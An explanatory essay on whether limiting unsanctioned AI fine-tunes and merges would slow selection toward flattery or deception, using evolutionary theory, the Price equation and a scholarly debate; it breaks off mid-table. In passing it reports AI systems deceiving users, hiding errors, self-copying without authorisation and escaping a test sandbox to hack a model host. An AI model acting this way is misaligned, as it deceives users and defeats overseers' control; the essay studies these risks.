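# Does limiting new AI variants slow selection among models already in use?

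## The proposal to limit new variants, and the objection to it

The many AI models in use behave differently, and people keep dropping some and taking up others. Some writers expect this competition to gradually shift AI behaviour towards conduct that people do not want, such as flattery or deception. Because natural selection requires differences, one proposed safeguard is to restrict new variants, including unapproved fine-tunes and merges, and agents that modify themselves. The objection is that the models already available differ from one another, and developers add further differences with every approved release, so the restriction may slow the change only a little.

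### How models multiply and spread

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to what the developer wants. The developer then releases a set of weights as a version, either by selling access to it over the internet or by publishing the file for anyone to download. A *sanctioned version* is a new or updated model that its developer has approved and released.

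After a developer releases a model, other people can build on it. A fine-tune is a model that somebody has trained further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights slightly. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, and a hobbyist might do it to stop a model from refusing requests. A merge combines the weights of two or more related models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across the models. Some agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code, can also alter themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose agents modify their own code, evaluate the results and keep the changes that work.

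An *unsanctioned variant* is a modified model made without the original developer's approval, or outside the rules that a proposed limit would set. Many fine-tuned models fall outside this definition, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service and others publish weights under licences that allow it. How much a limit covers therefore depends on which modifications its rules allow.

Models come into wider use in several ways. A person picks an assistant from a list. A software firm builds one model into its product, and thousands of customers use that model without choosing it. A government buys one model for its offices and bans another. A developer makes its new version the default and retires the old one. These decisions determine each model's *deployment share*, the fraction of total use that goes to it, whether measured in users, tasks or tokens (the fragments of text that models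 read and write). The *population* is all the models in use at a given time, each weighted by its deployment share.

A *value trait* is a measurable tendency in a model's conduct that bears on human interests, such as how often it flatters. Suppose assistants A and B each have half the users, and A flatters in 10 per cent of its replies and B in 30 per cent. The average, weighted by share of users, is 20 per cent. If B's share then grows to 70 per cent, the average rises to 24 per cent, though neither model has changed. That rise is a *value change*, a change over time in the share-weighted average of a value trait. People often call this "value drift", but in biology drift means random change. In this example, the value change comes entirely from *selection*, the process by which some models gain share from others. The difference between A and B is *standing variation*, because users can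 already choose between them. A third assistant, or a fine-tune of B, would add *new variation*.

### Three conditions for natural selection

The theory of natural selection does not require genes or living things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will favour selfish systems. As a step in that argument, he applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI.

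1. **Variation.** Individuals differ in their traits. One assistant tells a user that her business plan is weak, and another praises it.
2. **Inheritance.** Later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and keeps most of its parent's habits. Hendrycks, whose word for this is retention, also counts models trained from scratch, since developers reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before.
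3. **Differing success.** Some variants spread more than others. An assistant that users find pleasant gains subscribers, and more firms build it into their products.

All three conditions have to hold for the same trait before selection can shift it. If assistants differ in how much they flatter, but their gains and losses in share are unrelated to flattery or anything correlated with it, average flattery will change only by chance.

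### The case for a limit

In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose measures that would "gate replication" and "treat model variants as genetic material", along with measures to reshape selection pressures. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and set the selection criteria, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. One way to gate replication would be a rule that nobody may deploy a modified model without approval from its developer or a licensing body.

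The argument for limiting new variants is sound but incomplete. Selection only changes the shares of models that already exist. In the example above, even if B takes all of A's users, average flattery will stop rising at 30 per cent. The rise will also slow as B takes over, because less variation remains. Hendrycks cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, by which the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation present. Only a new model that flatters more than B can raise the average above 30 per cent, and keeping such models out would prevent that.

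Lo and Zhao use a theoretical model to give rough estimates of how quickly a population adjusts to a changed environment when one individual in 10,000 already has the behaviour that now works best. They count the generations until the population has recovered 99 per cent of the growth it was losing. This takes about 145 generations if each lineage's share of the population can change but its behaviour can't. It takes 22 if individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, and 6.2 if they can also try one variant of themselves per generation. If no individual has the better behaviour at the start, the population never recovers through selection alone. Lo and Zhao also prove that when the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variants only moves the population towards that behaviour faster. This result supports the advocates of a limit, who worry that the market rewards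 the wrong things.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) comes closer to value traits. Its simulated models hold "beliefs", each with a score on an alignment test and a separate true value for the world, and models with higher scores leave more offspring. Under strong selection, the average test score ended at 0.70 when offspring were exact copies of their parents and at 0.96 when mutation could swap in beliefs from outside. New variation therefore let selection raise test scores further. The models' true value did not improve along with their scores, and with mutation it fell slightly as selection grew stronger.

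Neither study describes the AI market. The environment in Lo and Zhao's model is a coin with changed odds, and its generations have no fixed length in months. The two studies do show that the mechanism is coherent. A limit on new variation can slow selection a great deal, provided it actually cuts off that variation.

### The objection in numbered premises

The objection attacks that proviso. The version below is assembled from standard evolutionary theory and is no single critic's published case.

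1. Selection acts on inherited differences whatever their origin. (Theoretical.)
2. Released models already differ in value traits. (Empirical.)
3. Deployment choices favour some of these models over others, in a way that goes along with their value traits. (Empirical.)
4. Sanctioned versions keep adding differences. (Empirical.)
5. Unsanctioned variants account for only a small part of the total, in use and in their effect on the average. (Empirical.)

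Therefore a limit on unsanctioned variants would leave most of the value change in place.

The theoretical premise follows from Lewontin's conditions, which do not specify where variation comes from, so an approved model counts as much as a pirated one. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), an article explaining the worry about evolving AI to general readers, makes the point in passing when it calls variation the fuel of natural selection and says that every new AI model supplies more of it.

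There is some evidence that released models differ. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which populations of agents played a repeated game. Each agent could gain at the others' expense, and later agents inherited the strategies that had done well. Agents running on Claude cooperated around 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. Those on GPT-4 began near 70 per cent and declined, and those on Gemini were often below 60 per cent. The experiment tested models from 2024 in one kind of game, so we can infer little from it about today's models. But it does show that three leading developers, all under commercial pressure and all selling a general assistant, had produced models that behaved quite differently.

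The effect of deployment choices is harder to determine. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that developers, consumers and regulators all influence which models people use, ban or copy, and it compares their choices to the forces that decide an organism's survival. It also ranks the pressure from users and developers discarding models well below the pressure from training, at least for now. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, also assume that people still have considerable influence over which systems are deployed and funded. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates such choices with 512 users who each run an AI assistant, where the less successful users copy the model and instructions of those who do better. The population never settles on a single type and keeps fluctuating around a favoured mix. But these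 simulated users copy success in games, while real buyers also consider price, speed and which models their employer has a contract for. The objection fails unless real buyers' choices correlate with flattery or deception in the models, and that has to be measured.

A limit on unsanctioned variants does not change the effects of sanctioned versions. Those versions could make the population of models more or less varied, depending on whether developers try something new or imitate a successful rival. A new version can also change the population's average conduct without any selection, because users move to it together and it behaves differently from the old one. This difference between a model and its successor is a *transmission change*.

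The claim that unsanctioned variants matter little is the weakest of the five premises, because a variant with a small share of use today can gain a large one. Its immediate effect may be small. If a rogue fine-tune that flatters in 90 per cent of its replies enters the population whose average flattery is 20 per cent, and takes 1 per cent of use proportionally from the other models, the average rises by 0.7 points, compared with the 4 points that came from B's growth. But in Lo and Zhao's adaptation model, rarity delays a better-adapted lineage without changing its long-run rate of spread. An unsanctioned variant that users prefer would therefore be a slow problem, and a limit that stopped it early would have done more than the variant's share of use suggested.

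Their model can also support the objection. The figure of 145 generations for selection alone depends heavily on the favoured lineage starting out rare. While it is rare, their formula gives a saving of about 28 generations for each tenfold increase in its starting share. Two established assistants, each with a third of the market, would not face that wait. The model also suggests that partial limits add little time. The time falls to 3.9 generations with ten new variants per generation and to 6.2 with one. A rule that removed nine variants in ten would add only about two generations, while removing the last one would add another sixteen.

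Eicher's simulation gives the objection only limited support. In runs without mutation where a tenth of the starting pool came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs (those that score well on the test and do harm) made up about 32 per cent of the total at the end. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the final count includes harmful, well-scoring beliefs from any cluster. Eicher also attributes most of the change without mutation to chance and starting conditions. The simulation still shows that harmful traits can become common with no new variants.

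An advocate could respond by extending the limit to sanctioned versions. That would cut off the new variation that selection needs, but it would also cut off the supply of better models. In Eicher's most successful scenario, which kept mutation on while the tests adapted and the evaluators improved, deceptive beliefs fell by about 9 percentage points relative to the baseline. The advocate could instead argue that approved versions are safe because a developer takes responsibility for them. That is doubtful on the evolutionists' own account, since Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong.

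### The order of the steps

Four of the five premises are empirical, and they may hold for some traits but not others. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds before regulators try to control replication or heredity. Anyone judging a limit on variants needs measurable thresholds too.

To assess the proposal, analysts would first identify the trait under selection and who does the selecting. They would then split the value change into the part that comes from shifting shares and the part that comes from models changing, and work out how far shifting shares alone could move the average among the models already in use. Next, they would measure selection among released models, the differences that developers' new versions add, and the differences that unsanctioned variants add. From these measurements, they would predict how a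 given cut in *variant supply*, the number of new variants that enter or are tried in a given period, would affect the value change. Last, they would compare that effect with what the same effort would achieve at another point in the process, such as the tests that models must pass or the terms on which governments buy them.

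## Deciding what is selected, and by whom

In the example of assistants A and B, the competitors were two models, success meant a larger share of users, and the users did the choosing. An analyst could instead describe the same market as companies competing for revenue, with an employer doing the choosing. Each of these decisions affects how much of a value change counts as selection, and therefore how much a limit on variants appears to help.

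### The unit

The narrowest practical unit is one exact set of weights. Suppose A's developer replaces A with a version that flatters in 16 per cent of its replies instead of 10, and all of A's users move to it. Average flattery rises from 20 to 23 per cent. If the unit is the set of weights, the rise is selection, because the old weights' whole share went to the new ones. If the unit is the model family (all the versions a developer releases under one name), the rise is a transmission change, because A's family kept its half of the market.

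Grouping models into families is convenient for market statistics, but it can hide the models that a limit would stop. Suppose unsanctioned fine-tunes make up a tenth of the use of B's family and flatter in 90 per cent of their replies. The family's average is then 36 per cent instead of 30. Someone who tracks only families will see the rise but won't know whether the developer or hobbyists caused it. To judge a limit on unsanctioned variants, analysts have to count those variants separately from the versions they came from.

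If the unit of selection is the developer, the data, the training procedure, and the tests a model must pass before release carry over from one model to the next. These practices can survive in a successor or a rival's product after the model itself disappears. A rule about modified weights does not stop one company from imitating another's methods.

A whole agent system is a wider unit than its weights because it also includes written instructions, stored memories and tools. Rana and Singh treat all of these as heritable when they persist, and want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for them. If an agent rewrites its own instructions and passes them to its copies, the system changes but its weights don't, so a limit on fine-tunes and merges would not cover it. A limit on every change to an agent system would, but it would also cover routine edits, such as a law firm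 changing its assistant's instructions.

Some writers consider selection on units smaller or larger than a model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes selection among "cognitive patterns", computations inside a single model that gain or lose influence over what it does. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual? (2025)* raises the possibility that people and AI might become so interdependent that selection acts on the combination. Cognitive patterns are a suitable unit for studying training, while selection on the combination of people and AI is speculative. Neither unit is something a customer picks from a list.

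### The measure of success

Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, and he counts copying, imitation and wider use as forms of propagation. A system can have a large share by one measure of propagation and a small share by another. Suppose A has 80 users who each process 1,000 tokens a day, and B, which programmers favour, has 20 users who each process 16,000. B then has 20 per cent of the users and 80 per cent of the tokens. If A flatters in 10 per cent of its replies and B in 30 per cent, average flattery is 14 per cent weighted by users and 26 per cent weighted by tokens. If B's users gave it more work, the token-weighted average would rise but the user-weighted average would not change.

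The way to weight models should depend on the harm being studied. Flattery affects people one at a time, so the number of users is a sensible weight. For an agent that conceals mistakes in the code it writes, the number of tasks better reflects the damage. Revenue doesn't measure harm directly, but it indicates what developers have reason to build next.

Descendants, the later models that people make from a given one, also matter because they show which traits future models will start from. A model with freely available weights might have few direct users but thousands of fine-tunes. It would be very successful as measured by descendants, and a ban on fine-tuning would by definition remove most of that success. The same ban would barely change its success as measured by tokens if few people used the fine-tunes. An advocate and a critic of the ban could each pick the measure that suits them,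 so researchers have to choose the measure before they see the data.

### The chooser

A limit on unsanctioned variants would affect the choices of users, firms, governments and developers in different ways.

| Chooser | Typical decision | Effect of the limit on that decision |
|---|---|---|
| User | Subscribes to an assistant, or downloads a model | Small for subscribers; large for people who download modified models |
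| Firm | Builds a model into a product | Depends on whether the rules let the firm deploy its own fine-tune |
| Government | Buys a model for its offices, or bans one | Small, because officials mostly choose among sanctioned versions |
| Developer | Releases one candidate out of several, sets the default, retires old versions | None, because the developer approves its own versions |

If nearly all the change in average flattery came from developers making new versions the default, a limit on outsiders' variants would achieve very little, however strong the selection. The limit could achieve a lot if most of the change came from people downloading modified models that they found more agreeable.

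### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks began this debate by arguing that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become the dominant force in AI development because competition weakens the measures people take to control it. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. His biological example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

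The mechanism he describes for AI works through the rules companies give their agents. One company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent only not to get caught breaking it. The agent under the looser rule has more options, so it generally performs better, and its owner gains ground on competitors. Other traits can spread similarly. An assistant may merely appear useful by telling users what they already believe. A system that an office uses throughout its daily work is harder to switch off, so it lasts longer. As companies hand over more decisions to AIs, the AIs begin to choose and build other AIs, and human preferences count for less.

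Looser rules make an agent more successful only in some circumstances. In Hendrycks's version, the agent risks getting caught only when the fines are smaller than the profits, so larger fines would reverse the advantage. He also defines selfishness very broadly. He writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, but a perfectly honest assistant could do that. Evidence that competition favours selfishness in his sense would therefore not show that it favours deception or flattery.

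Hendrycks's mechanism also gives less support to a limit on unsanctioned variants than one might expect, because it involves selection among developers' own products. He warns that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. The company with the looser rule has approved its own agent, so that agent is sanctioned.

The argument is verbal, with no estimate of how strong the pressure is or how quickly it works. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked people who warn of AI catastrophe to set out their reasoning in a formal model. The simulations and theorems from 2026 have begun to do this for evolving AI.

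### The domestication argument

The most detailed reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's three conditions, but they consider those conditions a minimum from which little follows about what will evolve. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which ranks evolving populations along several dimensions by how closely they resemble the standard biological case. The dimensions include how faithfully parents pass on their traits, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck.

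AI differs from the standard case in several ways. Animals inherit from their parents, whereas developers borrow freely from rivals, so lines of descent mix. New models can also differ from old ones by large, planned changes. Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference to be that intelligent agents direct the process. People influence which variations arise and, with greater consequences, which survive.

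Boudry and Friederich then compare AI to domesticated animals. By the usual biological criterion, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from having puppies. This process satisfies Lewontin's conditions and yields the opposite of selfishness. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal definition to show that AI is evolving, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind, with nobody choosing. They argue that AI is still domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself.

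They admit that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selects its AI systems for lethality has domesticated them too. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs that escaped human control and competed to reproduce would be a grave danger. They disagree with him about what a competitive market produces before then.

Boudry and Friederich turn to the history of other risky technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced it and accidents were expensive. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the legal settlements that followed the bombing of one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988. The unit of selection was the airline, and the measure of success was revenue. The case shows that competition can reward safety when the chooser fears the same outcome as the public.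 Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than an aircraft and that engineers don't understand its inner workings nearly as well. They think these differences make AI harder to regulate but give no reason to expect it to be selfish.

### Drexler's objection about the unit

Eric Drexler, in *The Resource Frame* (revised in 2026), questions whether whole AI systems are the right unit of selection. Selection acts on whether an animal survives to reproduce, so all its abilities must ultimately serve survival. In machine learning, Drexler argues, selection acts on parameters (the weights), architectures and training procedures. Training keeps the parameter settings that reduce errors, and researchers keep the architectures that learn efficiently and the procedures that reliably yield useful systems. None of this selects for a system's own persistence. Many products also contain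 no lasting individual, because they call dozens of models only briefly.

The objection is persuasive about survival drives. Nothing in this process gives a model a foundational reason to stay alive, although Drexler adds that language models can imitate the self-preserving behaviour of the people whose writing they learned from. But the objection leaves out some of what selects AI. Once training ends, customers choose between finished models, and Drexler writes that people deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes. A model can lose its users and disappear from the market without trying to survive, and this is enough to change the average conduct of the models in use.

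Drexler expects selection to favour pleasing people, and he compares the result to social media feeds that hold people's attention while making them addicted or polarised. If he is right, selection is more likely to produce flattery than a hunger for power. Successful training procedures also spread through publications and shared code, so a limit on modified weights would leave open a major source of new variation.

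### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction between controlled and uncontrolled evolution but believe that AI is approaching the uncontrolled kind. Their paper and the responses to it bear directly on who does the selecting.

Boudry and his opponents disagree about how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario. He discusses their main examples in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed into a journal commentary. Tierra is a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with no person setting the criteria, and it has produced parasites. His opponents think the Darwin Gödel Machine moves AI development closer to that state. Boudry replies that human-designed coding tests largely determine which of its agents have offspring. He is right about who chooses, because people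 still set the standard.

Another disagreement is over what breeders select for. Farmers bred for milk or coat colour, traits that did not affect their control over the animal. A figure from the PNAS paper, reproduced in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, contrasts this with selecting AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode control. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. The comparison is limited because a chess program's skill is of no use outside chess. An agent selected for its ability to write code and operate computers gains skills that could also help it get around restrictions.

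The dispute most relevant to a limit on variants is over how many people do the selecting. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues complain that he and Friederich assume central control. They argue that models with public weights are easy to copy and modify, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which ones succeed. They add that a developer may select for docility, and a downstream platform may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, since medieval farmers produced their crops through countless separate decisions, many of them unconscious. He argues that if a company breeds an AI to hold people's attention, the resulting harm comes from the company's wish for profit, as it did with cigarettes, not from blind evolution.

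In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues shift the argument from who chooses to what they can know about the AI. They write that evaluation of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that evaluators judge outward behaviour, and that this limits evaluators' ability to detect rare catastrophic failures. For example, a hypothetical model that fails disastrously in one task in a million would have about a 1 per cent chance of failing during a test of 10,000 tasks, but would fail about 100 times over 100 million tasks in use.

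Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders judged dogs by their appearance and behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true but only weakly reassuring, because breeders also sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, as he and Friederich had themselves mentioned. A fault in a popular model could do wider harm than a bad potato variety, since every copy would have it at once. Sanctioned versions have the same problem, because developers approve them using the same kind of test. The problem is therefore a stronger argument for better testing of all models than for a limit that exempts approved ones.

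Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. Boudry disagrees, maintaining that language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is doubtful in a market. If users keep an assistant because it seems more reliable when it hides its errors, its share of use does depend on hiding them. Boudry's earlier essay defends the view better by arguing that developers retrain models that behave deceptively. How well that works depends on how often developers notice the deception.

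On the urgency of the threat, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which models exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay adds a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Such cases weaken the claim that people fully control what AI systems do. An ecosystem scenario would also require altered copies that compete with one another over many generations.

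Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, by which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that caution has its own harms, citing opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged deadly air pollution from fossil fuels. Because the principle covers only cost-effective measures, even someone who accepts it needs to know whether a limit on variants would work. The two sides agree on a narrower measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

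### Whether choice by customers is breeding

A market for AI models doesn't fully fit either scenario. The breeder that Müller and colleagues describe both sets the selection criteria and controls reproduction. Customers set many of the criteria, because their spending determines which products succeed, but they don't decide which model gets a successor. Developers decide that, partly by watching what customers keep using, and nobody intends the average that results.

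Breeding can happen without an overall plan. Boudry and Friederich recount that Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and the breed changes as a side effect. Customers' choices resemble unconscious selection, which Boudry and Friederich place between deliberate breeding and wholly blind selection. They also accept that market competition can lead to outcomes that no participant intended.

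A trait can spread even if customers don't like it. Suppose B gives slightly more accurate answers than A and also flatters more. The two start with half the users each, and every month one in twenty of A's remaining users switches to B for its accuracy. After a year, B has 73 per cent of the users, and average flattery has risen from 20 per cent to about 24.6 per cent.

People choosing AI systems protect the public only against faults that they notice and mind. Airline passengers notice crashes, but AI users may enjoy flattery, and by definition they miss successful deception. Boudry himself says that pressure from companies, regulators and consumers has made AI systems obedient to the point of sycophancy. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In a consumer market, those pressures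 can favour bad conduct even when people control every release.

Boudry also suggests that having a wide variety of choosers makes AIs less likely to all converge on one type, just as dog breeds have diverged. This holds for traits on which tastes differ. Dog owners wanted different sizes and coats, but most of them wanted a dog that wouldn't bite, so the breeds all became less likely to bite. If most people like praise, having millions of choosers won't prevent a general rise in flattery.

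So calling the market a breeder scenario addresses the fear that AIs will evolve a will to dominate, but does little to address the fear of value change. In such a market, a limit on variants removes some options but doesn't change the choosers' preferences. Müller and colleagues also warn, drawing on medicine, that imperfect control of something that evolves selects for the ability to escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry endorses this warning for self-replicating AI. A partly enforced limit on variants could have a similar effect, since the modified models that stayed in circulation would tend to be the ones inspectors found hardest to recognise.

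A usable specification names the unit, the measure and the choosers for a single trait. For flattery in consumer assistants, the unit could be each released version, with unsanctioned variants counted separately. The measure could be the share of users, and the choosers would be subscribers and the developers who set the defaults. For concealed errors in coding agents, the unit should be the whole agent system, because instructions and tools affect what it reports. The measure should be the share of tasks, and the main chooser is the firm that buys the agent.

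## Splitting a change in values into its sources

Once analysts have chosen a trait, a unit and a measure of success, they can track the trait's average over time. Suppose they find that consumer assistants flattered in 34 per cent of replies at the start of a year and in about 38.5 per cent at the end. Users may have moved to assistants that flatter more, developers may have released updates that flatter more, and some people may have switched to unsanctioned variants. A limit on those variants would directly remove only their part of the rise, so analysts need a way to divide the rise among its sources. George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published a method for doing this in 1970.

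### The Price equation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from definitions alone, with no assumptions about genes. In the AI case, q is a model's deployment share at the start of a period, and z is its trait value. The share q′ is the combined share held at the end of the period by the model and everything descended from it, including updates and fine-tunes. The growth factor w is q′ divided by q, so a model whose share rises from 20 to 25 per cent has a w of 1.25. The transmission change Δz is the average trait value of the descendants minus that of the original. A model that nobody alters counts as its own descendant, so its Δz is zero.

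1. The starting average is the sum of q × z over all models.
2. The ending average is the sum of q′ × (z + Δz).
3. Since q′ equals q × w, the ending average is also the sum of q × w × z plus the sum of q × w × Δz.
4. Subtracting the starting average leaves two parts. One is the sum of q × w × z minus the sum of q × z. The other is the sum of q × w × Δz.
5. Shares add up to 1 at both dates, so the growth factors average exactly 1 when weighted by starting share. This makes the part without Δz equal to the covariance of w and z.

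The result is:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

E is an average weighted by starting shares. To calculate the covariance, an analyst subtracts 1 from each model's growth factor, multiplies the result by the model's trait minus the average trait, and averages the products. The covariance is positive when models with more of the trait tend to gain share. This selection term would be the whole change if every model stayed as it was. The transmission term, E(w × Δz), covers all the differences between models and their successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the same equation before turning to AIs that design their own descendants.

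The unit here is a model together with its descendants, so an update counts as transmission, as it did for model families.

### Three assistants and one update

In a new example with three assistants, A has 50 per cent of use and flatters in 20 per cent of its replies, B has 30 per cent of use and flatters in 40 per cent, and C has 20 per cent of use and flatters in 60 per cent. Over the year, A's share of use falls by a tenth, B's stays the same and C's grows by a quarter.

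| Assistant | Starting share | Growth factor | Ending share | Trait value | Contribution to selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.013 |

The average starts at 0.34. If only the shares changed and the models stayed the same, it would end at 0.36, so selection adds 0.02. Part of that rise comes from A's shrinking share, since A flatters less than average.

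Now suppose that A's developer releases an update during the year that raises A's trait from 0.20 to 0.25. The update adds 0.45 × 0.05, or 0.0225, and the average ends at 0.3825. The calculation uses A's ending share because the people who left A are not using the updated model. *Natural selection. III* makes the same point about organisms: a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the population's average transmission change, however much its offspring differ from it. (*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) is a paper on the Price equation.)

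Selection and transmission can also change the average in opposite directions, and *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* describes this as common in biology. If C's developer had cut C's flattery by 0.08 and nobody had updated A, the cut would have lowered the average by 0.02, exactly cancelling the increase from selection. Someone watching only the average would have seen no change, although users were still moving towards the most flattering assistant.

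Price showed that the selection term also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best relates growth to the trait. In the example the variance is 0.0244 and the slope is about 0.82, so an assistant that flatters in ten more replies per hundred tends to have a growth factor about 0.08 higher. Even a weak relationship can change the average a lot if the models differ enough. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, found a correlation of only 0.03 between the productivity of Danish firms in 2007 and their growth over the next three years. Selection among those firms still accounted for 83 per cent of the rise in average productivity, because productivity varied so much between them.

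### Adding unsanctioned variants

Suppose next that unsanctioned variants of the three assistants account for 3 per cent of all use by the end of the year, and that each flatters 0.1 more than the model it came from. Suppose also that their users would otherwise have used the parent model. The variants then add 0.03 × 0.1, or 0.003, to the year's rise, bringing it to 0.0455. A perfect ban on these variants would remove about 7 per cent of that total.

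If the variants hold 30 per cent of use and the gap is 0.4, they add 0.12, bringing the total rise to 0.1625. A perfect ban would remove about 74 per cent of that rise. The proportion removed depends on how the variants' contribution, which is their share of use multiplied by the gap, compares with the 0.0425 that came from selection and the approved update. Variants with 17 per cent of use and a gap of 0.25 would also contribute 0.0425, or half the total rise.

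This lets researchers check the objection's weakest premise, that unsanctioned variants matter little, by looking for two quantities. Both are needed, since even a popular fine-tune adds nothing if it behaves like its parent.

The ban's estimated effect depends on the assumption about where users would go. Suppose that the 3 per cent all use variants of C, and that under a ban they would switch to the updated A instead of returning to C. The average would then end at 0.372 instead of 0.3855, and the ban would remove about 30 per cent of the rise. The extra reduction lowers the selection term, because the variants' users had been part of C's growth. To estimate this reduction, researchers would need evidence on what people do when a model they like disappears.

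The Price equation can't supply that evidence. Gardner stresses that it is an identity, true of any change in an average, and makes no prediction. He reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's joke that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is useful information for a child learning what the game is about. Both points apply to a limit on variants. The equation can't predict the limit's effect, but using it prevents an analyst from counting the same rise twice and requires a record of which model each new one came from.

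The covariance also doesn't show why shares moved. It would be the same whether users enjoyed C's flattery or only wanted its better code, and with only a few large models, luck could account for much of it. To remove chance from the selection term, Gardner describes replacing each unit's actual growth with its expected growth over everything that might have happened, but the analyst then needs a model of how customers choose.

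### How economists divide productivity growth

Economists have faced a similar problem for decades. When an industry's average productivity rises, existing firms may have improved, or business may have moved to firms that were already better. New firms may have opened and poor ones closed. Holm shows that the Price equation, with entry and exit added, gives nearly the same formula that economists had developed separately:

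- **Selection, or the between-firm effect:** each surviving firm's change in share, multiplied by how far its initial productivity was above the industry average.
- **Learning, or the within-firm effect:** each surviving firm's change in productivity, multiplied by its ending share.
- **Entry:** each new firm's share, multiplied by how far its productivity is above the initial average.
- **Exit:** each closed firm's former share, multiplied by how far its productivity was below the initial average.

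The entry term is needed because some AI models have no parent in the population. Price's original equation assumes that every newcomer descends from an existing type. *Is information a selectable trait?* explains this limitation and points to a generalised form by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that allows immigration.

The populations in *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) had no immigrants, so the original version was enough for them. A model that a new developer trains from scratch counts as an immigrant.

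The split can depend heavily on how analysts class a new model. In an example that leaves out the unsanctioned variants, a model D appears during the year, flatters in half its replies and takes 10 per cent of use, drawn proportionally from the other three models. The average ends at about 0.394. If D has no parent, entry adds 0.016 and selection adds 0.018. If D is a fine-tune of C, the market is the same but D's users count towards C's growth. Selection then adds 0.044, and D's own transmission change is −0.01 because D flatters less than C. If D's users would otherwise have gone to C, banning D would have raised average flattery.

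Analysts can also apply the equation within its own transmission term by treating each industry as a population of firms. In Denmark from 1992 to 1999, Holm found that workers moved to the more productive firms within each industry, which added 2.19 percentage points to productivity growth. They also moved towards less productive industries, which subtracted 0.76 points. *Spatial Selection and the Multiscale Dynamics of Urban Change* (2025) uses more levels, dividing income growth in Illinois among neighbourhoods, communities and counties. Shifts within and between AI markets could also oppose each other. If use moved from consumer assistants to coding agents that flatter less, overall flattery could fall even while the most flattering product in each market gained share.

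Economists disagree about where to put the overlap between the two main effects. In the three-assistant example, A changed and lost share in the same year. The table shows five ways to divide the same rise of 0.0425, which excludes D and the unsanctioned variants.

| Method | Shifting shares | Models changing | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A's update by its ending share (Price) | 0.0200 | 0.0225 | None |
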